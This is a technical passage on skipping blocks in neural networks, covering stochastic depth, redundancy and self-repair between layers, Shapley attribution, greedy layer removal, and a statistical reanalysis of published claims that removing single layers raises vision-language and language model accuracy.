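Stochastic depth makes a skip familiar to the network by switching off random blocks in each training batch. In the usual version, later blocks are missing more often. With $L$ blocks, the network keeps block $l$ with probability

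$$p_l = 1 - \frac{l}{L}(1 - p_L)$$

where $p_L$ is the probability of keeping the last one. For 54 blocks and $p_L = 0.2$, an average batch uses 32 blocks. The later blocks therefore learn to work with many different combinations of earlier ones, and zero becomes a normal value for a missing output.

Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, used stochastic depth training to build image classifiers that can skip blocks when a device is busy. They trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and allowed 51 of them to be skipped, all except the first in each of the three stages. They measured accuracy after skipping each of these blocks individually, and the network then skipped blocks in order, starting with the one whose removal reduced accuracy least.

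Skipping 20 blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.23 points, while skipping 36 lowered it by about 10 points, to 81.51%. If training used a $p_L$ near 0.2, the network with 20 blocks skipped is about as deep as it was in an average training batch, which may be why accuracy fell so little. Korol and colleagues ranked the blocks and measured the final accuracy on the same test set, so the small losses are probably slightly understated.

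In their comparison, a network trained with stochastic depth tolerated skipping much better than an ordinarily trained one. Veit and colleagues found only a slight improvement, but they deleted single blocks, which did little harm to the ordinary network anyway. The advantage is easier to see when many blocks are missing.

A network trained with skipped blocks can still depend heavily on particular ones. Korol and colleagues also tried 500 different selections of blocks to skip. With 37 of the 54 blocks skipped, the best and worst selections differed by 49.61 points.

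In a network trained with some block outputs missing, skipping a block measures the loss of its information more cleanly, because the later blocks have learned to handle a missing output. But Li and Janson point out that this training also encourages the network to spread the same computation over several components, so that it can work without any one of them. This makes the skip scores less useful for finding where the network performs a given computation.

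Retraining with stochastic depth can't settle whether a block in an existing network is harmful, because retraining produces different weights and the block at the same position may have learned to do something else. But if the network was already trained this way, a confirmed gain from skipping a block is less likely to be a side effect of giving later blocks an unfamiliar residual stream. For a network trained without stochastic depth, the mean replacement and the size-matched null are more practical checks because they leave its weights unchanged.

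## Redundancy and compensation between blocks

A sweep skips one block at a time, so every score comes from a network in which all the other blocks still run. Even accurate scores can therefore mislead anyone who wants to remove several blocks or find the source of an error. Two blocks may do the same job, so that skipping either one has little effect. Later blocks may also change their output after a skip, which can hide the skipped block's effect or reverse it.

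### When either of two blocks is enough

Suppose the right answer is "positive", the stream starts at −1, and blocks A and B each add 2. The final sum is 3 with both blocks, 1 with only one of them and −1 with neither. Skipping A or B alone leaves the answer correct, but skipping both makes it wrong. In a sweep that skips one block at a time, each block would look redundant, but each is redundant only while the other is running.

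The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, gives both blocks some credit. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy with only the blocks in the set $S$ running. The experimenter starts with every block skipped, switches the blocks on in a random order, and records how much accuracy rises when block $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

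$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ blocks. In the example, whichever block comes first raises accuracy from 0% to 100%, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit, or 50 points. The values always add up to the difference between the full network and the network with no blocks.

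For the final sum in the three-block example, where the blocks were $2h$, $-h$ and $h-1$, the same calculation gives Shapley values of 4/3 for block 1, −19/6 for block 2 and −1/6 for block 3. These add up to −2, the change in the sum from 1 to −1. Skipping block 1 in the full network does not change the final sum, but its Shapley value is positive because it raises the sum whenever block 2 is off.

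### Total and direct effects

Skipping a block removes its contribution from the residual stream and changes the input to later blocks, so their contributions change too. The total effect on the network's output includes both changes. To measure the direct effect, which includes only the loss of the skipped block's own contribution, the experimenter skips the block but holds every later block's contribution at its value from the run with no blocks skipped.

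In the three-block example, the full network ends at $1 + 2 - 3 - 1 = -1$. When block 2 is skipped, block 3 receives 3 instead of 0 and adds 2 instead of −1, so the sum is $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$, a total change of 6. With block 3's output held at −1, the sum is $1 + 2 - 1 = 2$, a direct change of 3. Here are both effects for all three blocks:

| Skipped block | Total change | Direct change | Change in later blocks' output |
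|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 2 | +6 | +3 | +3 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Later blocks compensate for a skipped block when their response has the opposite sign to the direct change from the skip, as happens when block 1 is skipped. When block 2 is skipped, the signs match, so block 3 makes the effect larger.

Skipping each block in turn measures its total effect, which includes any changes it causes in later blocks. In a transformer that answers with one token, measuring the direct effects too takes almost no extra compute. For each block, the program subtracts the block's output at the answering position from the final residual stream, keeps the final normalization's scale fixed, and applies the output layer. For a block suspected of hurting accuracy, comparing the two effects shows whether the gain from skipping it comes from removing its own contribution or from how later blocks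 respond.

### How much later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model with DeepMind's Chinchilla design. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of the attention or MLP half of one block with its output on other prompts, then measured the change in the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred answer.

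For most layers, the total effect of removal was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer might also break later ones. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was removed, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was also fairly predictable from the direct effect, with a linear fit explaining 92% of its variance at layer 23 of 32.

McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of compensation. In some examples, removing one attention layer made a slightly later one contribute more, which is the "Hydra effect" of the title. The MLP halves of late blocks also tended to push down the preferred answer, and did so less when the attention layer supporting that answer was removed. The model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, so a network can compensate for missing parts without having been trained with parts missing.

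Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts, using a million tokens for several of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

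Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A handful of examples is therefore weak evidence that a component is harmful.

Part of the repair came from the final normalization, which divides the stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

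$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which the normalization multiplies by $S/S'$. If that ratio is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If it is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last attention layer of a small model, where only the normalization could compensate. This rescaling changes the model's confidence but not its top answer, so it may explain why a block looks harmful by log-probability but not by accuracy.

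One rough estimate is that normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute to normalization at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mostly individual neurons on a true-or-false task and measured effects differently.

They also disagree with Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair probably has no single explanation. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false signal. They set these neurons to several values between their normal activation and their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how other components' contributions changed. The responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on when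 the signal fails should show a flat response and then a jump. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons.

On this account, the later component always opposes the earlier one, and removing the earlier one only stops that opposition. Block 2 in the three-block example does this by always writing the negative of its input. The evidence is good for the components tested, but Ahmad and colleagues chose them because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. A similar test for a block in a sweep is to lower its gate in steps and record whether later blocks' outputs change gradually or suddenly.

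### Recovery after a skipped layer

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped whole layers in six tabular foundation models. These are transformers that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, on 49 two-class data sets.

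To follow the recovery, they trained a separate decoder for each layer to make predictions from the stream at that depth. They then skipped each layer in turn and measured the performance of all the later decoders. Skipping a middle or late layer lowered performance, which then recovered over the following layers, most visibly in TabPFN(v2). Skipping the first layer usually did lasting damage. Two models tolerated early skips better, probably because they process the table more heavily before the first layer.

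The experiment shows where the skipped network catches up with the full one, but the size of the first drop is hard to interpret. The decoders were trained on the full network, so if layer 5 is skipped, its decoder receives the stream from layer 4, which it wasn't trained on. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from the decoder. The two networks can also converge without any layer changing its behavior in response to the skip, because later layers may add enough evidence in both networks for ROC-AUC to level off. Testing whether later layers respond to the skip would require comparing their outputs with and without it.

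### Removing groups and pairs

If blocks compensate for one another, removing several together should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Kousar and Zia tested this in MambaVision by replacing the outputs of all the Mamba halves, or all the attention halves, with their averages. Across the three model sizes, the damage was 3.67 to 8.44 times the sum of the damage from individual replacements.

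Such a ratio doesn't have to come from anything the blocks compute. Suppose damage grows with the square of the disturbance's length. Six equal disturbances in the same direction add up to one six times as long, which does 36 times the damage of one, or six times the sum. If the six disturbances are perpendicular, the damage only equals the sum. Kousar and Zia therefore ran size-matched nulls for whole groups. One version used a different channel order for each block, which destroys any alignment between the disturbances. The other used the same order for all blocks in a stage, which preserves it. These are the results for MambaVision-T with the aligned null, as losses in accuracy points:

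| Group | Sum of single removals | Removed together | Ratio | Aligned null, together | Ratio to the sum of single nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba halves | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.67 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Six attention halves | 2.96 | 20.58 | 6.96 | 7.81 | 2.52 |

Alignment explains some of the compounding, since the null with separate orders caused a loss of only 4.22 points for the attention group. But in all three sizes, the aligned nulls compounded by a factor of only 1.39 to 2.52, so most of the damage from removing a group depends on what the blocks computed. In the single-block tests, by contrast, nulls reproduced nearly all the damage.

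For nine of the 66 pairs of blocks in MambaVision-T, skipping both blocks reduced accuracy by significantly more than the sum of their separate losses. Each of these pairs consisted of two blocks of the same type, and seven were direct neighbors. For the four strongest pairs, the extra loss was 0.49 to 2.16 points. Aligned nulls reproduced most of it, with extra losses of 0.40 to 1.32 points, and only the strongest pair had a significantly larger extra loss than its null. A large extra loss is therefore weak evidence that two blocks perform the same function, unless an aligned null produces a much smaller one.

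Kousar and Zia describe the group result as compensation, but they didn't measure how the remaining blocks changed their outputs. Redundancy alone would produce the same result. In the example with A and B, neither block responds to the other, and the loss compounds only because the answer changes when the sum crosses zero.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that particular attention heads act as backups. It studied GPT-2-small on the same name-completion task that Li and Janson used. Three attention heads help to write the right name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. The right name's lead over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing the three main heads changed it by only 0.28. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

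Gong and colleagues found such backups by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the full model and once with the main heads removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, while the best method that used only the full model reached 67%. The 94% fell to about 40%, worse than chance, when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups responded to the loss of the main heads in particular. When they removed the main heads but froze the selected heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell sharply.

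### When a later block over-corrects

The same interactions can make a block look harmful. Suppose the right answer is "positive", the stream starts at 0.5, and block A adds 2. Block B then subtracts 1.5 times whatever A added, so the final sum is −0.5, which is wrong. Skipping A gives 0.5, because B then has nothing to subtract, and skipping B gives 2.5. Either skip fixes the answer, so both blocks look harmful, although A pushes towards the right answer and B causes the error by overcorrecting.

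Skipping A lowers the sum by 2 if B's output is held at −3 (the direct effect), but raises it by 1 if B's output can change (the total effect). The best repair is to turn B down. Any gate below 5/6 on B gives the right answer, and a gate below 2/3 also keeps some of A's contribution.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports layers that partly undo one another in five of seven families of language models. The study compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. Vectors from neighboring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart did not. At that similarity, if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

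Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution between zero and double before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition to that contribution grew roughly in proportion. At zero, which is equivalent to a skip, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution instead, most strongly in early layers. The next layer therefore partly replaced what the skip had removed. They caution that this could be a separate kind of self-repair, since the model never receives residual streams altered this way in normal use.

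The correction also varied by direction. The next layer removed nearly everything the first had written in some directions and strengthened it in others. A correction tuned to ordinary text could plausibly overshoot on a narrow task. These results make it reasonable to suspect that over-correction can make a layer look harmful, but Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so they didn't show this happening in any layer.

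### When the harmful block is correcting another block's error

A block can also look harmful because it compensates for another block's error. Suppose a network classifies examples by the sign of a score, which starts at 1 for the 40% of examples that are positive and at −1 for the 60% that are negative. Block A wrongly subtracts 2 from the positive examples only. Block B then adds 2 to every score, which corrects the positive examples but makes the negative ones positive too. Skipping B raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, while skipping A leaves it at 40%.

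The full network has 40% accuracy. Skipping A leaves accuracy at 40%, because B still makes the network misclassify the negative examples. Skipping B raises it to 60%, so a sweep would identify B as the harmful block and A as redundant. Skipping both raises it to 100%, and B's correction is needed only because A introduces an error.

This is one of several ways that skipping blocks one at a time can hide what a set of blocks does. The table gives accuracy changes in points. The Shapley values use the opposite sign convention, so a positive value means that a block raises accuracy.

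| Situation | Skip A | Skip B | Skip both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either block is enough to make the answer right | 0 | 0 | −100 | +50, +50 |
| Either block is enough to make the answer wrong | 0 | 0 | +100 | −50, −50 |
| Both blocks make the same correction, and the network needs it only once | +50 | +50 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| B makes up for A's error | 0 | +20 | +60 | −20, −40 |

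The first two rows have identical single-skip results but opposite results when both blocks are skipped, so no calculation based on single skips can distinguish them. The second row can occur when a positive example starts at 1 and both blocks subtract 2. The sum is −3 in the full network, −1 with one block skipped and 1 with both skipped. The third can occur when a positive example starts at 3, a negative one starts at 1, and both blocks again subtract 2. Skipping one block corrects the positive example, but also skipping the other makes the negative example wrong.

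Gong and colleagues prove that a backup component which does nothing in the full network can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it. The two differ only after the main component is removed.

### Pairs, greedy removal and Shapley estimates

Finding sets of blocks that together hurt accuracy requires skipping several blocks at once. A network with 32 blocks has more than four billion possible combinations, so every practical method leaves some of them untested.

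| Method | Runs for 32 blocks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single skips | 32 | Any effect that needs two or more skips |
| Second sweep with one chosen block already skipped | 31 more | Sets that don't contain the chosen block |
| All pairs | 496 more | Effects that need three or more skips |
| Greedy removal of four blocks | 122 | Sets in which the first removal doesn't help |
| Shapley estimate from 100 random orders | About 3,100 | Harm that appears only when nearly all the blocks are running |

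**Pairwise tests** measure the interaction between blocks $a$ and $b$,

$$I_{ab}=\Delta_{ab}-\Delta_a-\Delta_b$$

where $\Delta$ is the accuracy change from a skip. In the table of four situations, this is −100, +100, −100 and +40. The estimate combines four measured accuracies, so it needs a lot of data. Kousar and Zia's intervals for two of their weakest neighboring pairs were about ±0.14 points with 50,000 images. With 1,000 similar images, they would be about ±1 point.

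Testing only neighboring pairs takes less compute, but it would miss two of Kousar and Zia's nine significant pairs. Testing only the two halves of one layer would miss more. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) measured interactions between parts of different layers of a small Qwen model in three of five test cases.

A second sweep applies Gong and colleagues' idea to blocks. The experimenter keeps one suspicious block switched off and skips each of the others in turn. If the block kept off is B in the error-correction example, this one sweep finds A. The method also works when a set of blocks is already off. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a component's effect is then the sum of its interactions with every subset of that set, so the experimenter doesn't have to test each subset. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this sum. Their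 ranking uses only the size of each effect, but a search for harmful blocks has to use the signed change in accuracy.

**Greedy removal** repeatedly tests skipping each remaining block and removes the one whose absence reduces accuracy least. Removing $k$ of $L$ blocks takes $kL - k(k-1)/2$ runs, so removing 24 of 48 takes 876. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this method to remove about half the layers of a 48-layer Mamba model with little loss of accuracy on one name-completion task, and they saw similar robustness in GPT-2-small.

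Greedy removal solves the error-correction example, since it first removes B and then finds A. It fails on the second row of the table if it stops as soon as no skip raises accuracy, because neither single skip helps and it never tries the pair. Continuing past steps with no gain would find the pair here, but with 32 blocks there may be many such steps and no reason to choose one over another. Each step also picks the best of many noisy scores, so the final selection of blocks needs to be tested on data not used in the search.

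Shapley estimates average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. They would distinguish the first two rows of the table, and they attribute some of the harm in the fourth to A. But the sweep measures only the effect of skipping a block from the full network, and that effect has a weight of just $1/n$ in the Shapley value, or about 3% with 32 blocks. Most of the remaining weight goes to networks with many blocks missing, which may perform at chance. In the third row, both blocks are harmful in the full network but have a Shapley value of zero.

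To support a claim about harm in the trained network, it makes more sense to test versions of that network with only one or two blocks skipped. Skipping each block alone, then repeating the sweep with each of three candidates already skipped, takes 125 runs. Any promising pairs can then be evaluated on the test set alongside the single candidates, with the significance correction covering both.

### The causal claim a sweep supports

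If the gain also appears on fresh examples, it supports the claim that setting this block's output to zero and letting later blocks respond causes accuracy to rise by the measured amount, for this trained network, task and metric. The experimenter runs the same examples both ways and changes only whether the block is skipped, so nothing else can explain the difference. The uncertainty comes from the choice of examples and any randomness in the answers.

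Skipping a block measures its total effect with all the other blocks present, but doesn't show what the block computes. The same gain in accuracy can occur because the block writes false evidence, writes good evidence that a later block over-corrects, or repairs an error that is rare on the test examples. A zero effect is also ambiguous, since block 1 in the three-block example triples the stream and still has no total effect. Learning what a block computes requires examining its inputs and outputs and testing predictions about how particular changes to them affect the answer.

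An accuracy gain from skipping a block also doesn't show that training without the block would help. During training, the other blocks adapted to its presence, and in a new network they would learn different weights. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that most middle and late layers in their tabular models seemed dispensable when skipped one at a time. They then trained three small models of a similar kind from scratch, with six layers, one layer, or one layer that runs six times in a row. The single-layer model was clearly worse, but the repeated layer performed almost as well as six separate ones, so repeated computation seems to matter more in these models than different weights at each step. Going from six layers to one is a much bigger change than skipping one layer, but the result shows why individual skips are a poor guide to how deep a new network should be.

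A trained network can depend on a component that another network, trained without it, can compensate for. Kousar and Zia cite MambaOut, an image classifier trained without the recurrent part of the Mamba block, which matches the original design on ImageNet. Yet removing all the Mamba halves from the trained MambaVision-T lowers accuracy by 3.9 points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the architectures differ and the removed parts aren't identical.

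## Published cases in which skipping a block raised accuracy

Two groups have looked for blocks that lower accuracy, and both report gains of ten points or more from removing a single block. Liu and colleagues studied vision-language models, where the largest gains involve only a handful of questions. Naim, Sharma and Asher (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, studied language models. The gains they report are too large to be chance, but they mostly appear where the full model scored far below its ability, so removing a layer may have repaired the format of the answers rather than the reasoning.

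### Attention halves in vision-language models

Liu and colleagues zeroed the attention half of each layer in the language part of LLaVA-Next, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. They measured accuracy on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about images. For 54.1% of the tasks, zeroing some single layer raised accuracy by more than 5%. For Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model, the share was 75.6%. They call such layers "task-interfering".

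Chance alone could produce shares this high. MMMU's validation set has 30 questions in each of its 30 subjects, so two extra right answers are a gain of 6.7 points. Suppose all 32 layers are harmless and skipping any one of them switches 10% of answers between right and wrong. If errors are independent between layers, the best skip should appear to raise accuracy by about 12 points. If layers share errors as much as Hu and Tang measured, the apparent gain would still be 8 or 9 points. Even if each skip switched only 3% of answers, the chance of at least one gain above 5 points would be about 80% with independent errors.

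(The figure of 54.1% can't be a share of 30 subjects. It does match 20 out of 37, which would be the subjects, MMMU's six broader disciplines and the overall score. The disciplines contain more questions, so chance gains are smaller there.)

Their second experiment is better because it tests the chosen layer on separate questions. A procedure called TaLo picks the layer for each task using 10, 15 or 20 probe examples. The main results cover ten tasks from five multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the average accuracy changes in points:

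| Model | 10 probe examples | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | +3.91 | +5.36 | +2.74 |
| Qwen2-VL | +1.67 | +1.39 | −0.34 |

A third model, InternVL2 with 26 billion parameters, gained 3.16 points with 10 probe examples and 2.43 with 15, on a different set of eight tasks. The paper's headline figures of 10.4 points for LLaVA-Next on physical geography and 16.6 points for Qwen2-VL on maps are the largest gains among the ten main tasks. Both tasks come from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

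### Recounting the gains in questions

The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each ScienceQA task, but the percentages reveal it. Qwen2-VL scored 31.0%, 45.2% and 16.7% on maps with a layer zeroed, which is 13, 19 and 7 out of 42. LLaVA-Next's scores on the same task also fit 42. The same method works for other tasks:

| Model and task | Test questions | Full model's accuracy | Questions gained with 10, 15 and 20 probe examples |
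|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, physical geography | 29 | 28–31% | 2, 3, 1 |
| Qwen2-VL, maps | 42 | 17–29% | 1, 7, 0 |
| LLaVA-Next, geography of the Americas | 20 | 10–20% | 4, 1, 4 |
| Qwen2-VL, geography of the Americas | 20 | 10% | 3, 0, 1 |
| Qwen2-VL, solutions (chemistry) | 45 | 20–22% | 1, 4, 7 |
| LLaVA-Next, instance reasoning | 230–240 | 54% | 10, 10, 10 |
| LLaVA-Next, mathematics | 230–240 | 30–31% | 6, 7, 7 |

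The headline gains are therefore three questions on physical geography and seven on maps. The physical geography gain can't be statistically significant, because even if skipping the block fixed three answers and broke none, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. For maps, seven fixed and none broken would give 0.016, but nine fixed and two broken would give 0.065. The maps gain is also the largest of 60 results in the main table, and it fell to one question with 10 probe examples and zero with 20. The three runs may have picked different layers, so there could still be a layer worth skipping that most of the probe sets failed to identify.

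The average also depends heavily on the maps task. Without it, Qwen2-VL's average change with 15 probe examples falls from +1.39 points to −0.30.

Several of the full models' scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. For example, both models scored 10% on the geography of the Americas in at least one run. A below-chance score on 20 questions is probably due to bad luck or a strong bias towards the wrong letters. Almost any disturbance would change some of the model's answers and tend to move the score back towards 25%. A size-matched null could test this explanation.

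The choice of tasks makes this more likely. Liu and colleagues concentrated on tasks where the full model did poorly and left out tasks whose sweeps showed mostly losses. This is reasonable for what they describe as a proof of concept. But those sweeps used the same benchmarks, so the test questions may have influenced which tasks appear in the results, even though they didn't influence the choice of layer.

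MMStar, a benchmark with 250 questions in each of six categories, shows how much this matters. The main table includes instance reasoning and mathematics. An additional experiment with 10 probe examples covers all six categories:

| Category | Zeroing | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Fine-grained perception | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Instance reasoning | +3.8 | −2.8 |
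| Science and technology | +1.0 | −5.2 |
| Logical reasoning | −3.8 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| Average | +0.32 | −0.53 |

The two categories in the main table have the largest gains from zeroing. The percentages fit 210 test questions per category, so the average gain of 0.32 points is a net gain of four questions out of 1,260. A third method, which sets every weight in the attention half to the mean weight, lowered accuracy by 1.14 points on average. (This is different from replacing the block's output with its mean.)

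Liu and colleagues claim that the harm doesn't depend on the method of intervention, citing the correlation between accuracies under zeroing and uniform scaling. But differences in task difficulty inflate that correlation. In the table, the two methods' accuracy changes have the same sign in only two of the six categories. The layer was chosen separately for each method, though, so a fairer test would correlate the two methods' accuracy changes at the same layers.

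### What remains of the vision-language result

LLaVA-Next's gains are harder to attribute to chance than Qwen2-VL's. Its accuracy rose in 27 of 30 combinations of task and probe size and fell in two, while Qwen2-VL's rose in 12 and fell in 13. The 30 results aren't independent, because the three probe sizes share many test questions. But with 10 probe examples, LLaVA-Next improved on all ten tasks. If the tasks had been fixed in advance, a sign test on those ten results would give $p = 0.002$.

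Instance reasoning is the best single case, with a net gain of ten correct answers at every probe size. The p-value is 0.013 if zeroing the layer fixed 12 answers and broke 2, but 0.064 if it fixed 17 and broke 7. The paper reports only the net change, so we can't tell which split is closer to the truth.

Liu and colleagues also compared TaLo with fine-tuning on the same few examples. Averaged over the three probe sizes, instance reasoning accuracy was 54.0% for the full model, 55.6% with LoRA (which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged) and 58.3% with TaLo. On mathematics the scores were 30.5%, 32.2% and 33.3%. These are again the two MMStar categories where TaLo did best, so the comparison probably overstates TaLo's advantage.

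For the same two categories, they repeated the choice of layer on 50 bootstrap samples at each probe size. The choices stayed concentrated in a few layers, which differed between the two tasks. This is some evidence that the probe examples contain information about the layers, but part of the stability could come from how TaLo handles ties. With 10 examples, accuracy moves in steps of 10 points, and the best of 32 harmless layers would tie with another about half the time. TaLo then adds more examples, and if the tie remains, it picks the layer nearest the output. This rule makes the same few layers more likely to be picked, whatever the examples contain. The rule can't explain all of the stability, since only one of the six layers picked for the MMStar categories is near the end of the network.

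Zeroing a second layer as well didn't help. For two of the six categories, the search found no second layer worth zeroing. For the other four, the pair scored below the single layer. In mathematics, for example, the pair reached 25.7%, compared with 31.0% for the single layer. The researchers conclude that interfering layers are sparse. We would also expect this result if the second choice were mostly noise, because zeroing an arbitrary extra layer usually lowers accuracy.

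The clustering of tasks is less convincing. Liu and colleagues describe each of nearly 100 tasks by a list of accuracy changes, one per skipped layer, and define the distance between two tasks as one minus the correlation of their lists. They report seven clusters that match human categories, such as quantitative reasoning. But the published clusters put electronics, psychology and plant reproduction in two clusters each, and put image emotion with biology and engineering. Some of the similarity also comes from the method and the choice of tasks. Skipping a layer that every task depends on lowers accuracy sharply on all of them, which makes their lists correlate, and MMMU's broad disciplines contain the same questions as their subjects. A useful check would be to split each task's questions in half and compute a list for each half. If the lists reflect real differences between tasks, a task's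 two halves should resemble each other more than they resemble other tasks.

So none of these layers has met the decision rule for harmful blocks. Skipping an attention half probably raises LLaVA-Next's accuracy by a few points on some tasks. The results for Qwen2-VL are no better than chance would produce. These results apply only to attention halves.

### Greedy removal in language models

Naim and colleagues removed whole layers with TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination), a greedy removal method that scores each candidate by accuracy on a validation set for one task. It stops when every further removal would take accuracy below a threshold, which was the full model's accuracy in the experiments. It returns the most accurate model it found and the smallest one that still matches the full model's accuracy. The validation sets had 500 to 1,500 examples, far more than TaLo's 10 to 20. On one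 A100 GPU, a search took about an hour for tasks with a one-token answer and about three hours for mathematics.

Naim, Sharma and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt. The best pruned model beat the full one in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain for Llama 3.1 8B was on GSM8K-Hard, a subset of GSM8K problems with more than five premises each. Removing layer 3 alone raised accuracy there from 39.0% to 59.0%. They published the revised paper at a computational linguistics conference in 2026.

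A gain of 20 points is too large to come from picking the luckiest layer. The scores in that table are consistent with a test of 500 questions. On a test that size, if skipping a layer had no real effect on accuracy, the best of 32 layers would still show a gain of about 2.9 points by chance if each skip switched 10% of the answers between right and wrong, and about 6.5 points if it switched half of them. TALE also picked the same layer, layer 3, with 200, 500 and 1,000 validation examples.

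The smaller gains are less certain. Some of the 45 combinations gained less than 2 points, and a few of those would probably turn out negative on fresh data. Naim and colleagues report measuring accuracy on the test portions of the data sets, but their best model is the highest point on a curve of accuracy after each removal. If that curve shows test accuracy, they used the test set to help choose how many layers to remove. MATH500 has only 500 problems, so a validation set of 500 would have to include the test problems or come from elsewhere in the larger MATH collection.

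The paper reports results on two different splits of the data, which allows a rough check for the winner's curse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain in the seed study was smaller than or about equal to the original gain on all nine benchmarks, which is the pattern the winner's curse would produce. The gain shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles with two options, and from 3.1 to 0.9 on CommonsenseQA. The check doesn't work for Qwen 2.5 7B, because five of its nine rows match to the second decimal across the two tables, although the caption says that the splits differ.

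The seed study gives little evidence that the gain would hold on other questions. Over five random seeds, the standard deviations were 0.12 to 0.35 points. If each seed drew a new set of 500 questions, sampling alone would give an accuracy of 59% a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The variation between seeds must therefore come mostly from randomness in decoding.

### Low baselines and answer format

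The full models' scores are often suspiciously low. Lucie 7B, a French-English model, scored 13.0% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing gives 25%. A model scores this far below chance on a large test only if it systematically avoids the right answer or often fails to produce a valid answer letter. Removing eight layers raised Lucie 7B's score to 54.0%.

Worked examples in the prompt show a model what an answer should look like. If a removal mainly repairs the format, its benefit should shrink when the prompt contains such examples. Naim and colleagues ran TALE both ways, using eight examples for mathematics and five for the other tasks:

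| Model and task | Without examples, full → pruned | With examples, full → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | 39.0 → 59.0 | 60.7 → 60.7 (no layer removed) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 48.8 → 53.8 | 59.2 → 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench | 77.2 → 85.6 | 70.0 → 83.6 |
| Lucie 7B, MMLU | 13.0 → 54.0 | 41.0 → 43.4 |
| Lucie 7B, BoolQ | 53.0 → 74.0 | 77.6 → 79.1 |
| Lucie 7B, CommonsenseQA | 54.2 → 68.6 | 55.4 → 69.7 |

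The three largest gains nearly or completely disappear. With eight examples, the full Llama model scores 60.7% on GSM8K-Hard, slightly more than the pruned model scores without examples, and TALE finds nothing worth removing. The two columns may use different questions, but that can't explain changes this large.

A second problem with the mathematics tests is that Naim and colleagues capped answers at 200 tokens and counted only a final answer in a fixed format after the reasoning. Removing a layer could therefore raise accuracy just by making the model write less. On another split, the full Llama model scored only 15.1% on GSM8K-Hard, a difference of 24 points. That is too large for chance, so the prompt, the parser or the token limit probably changed. With a standard evaluation program, the model scored 43% on ordinary GSM8K, where He and colleagues measured 79.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

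Naim and colleagues acknowledge that their format requirement could lower scores, but argue that relative changes remain valid because the same rule applied to every model. That argument holds only if removing a layer doesn't affect how well the model follows the rule. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing a single layer can change this kind of behavior.

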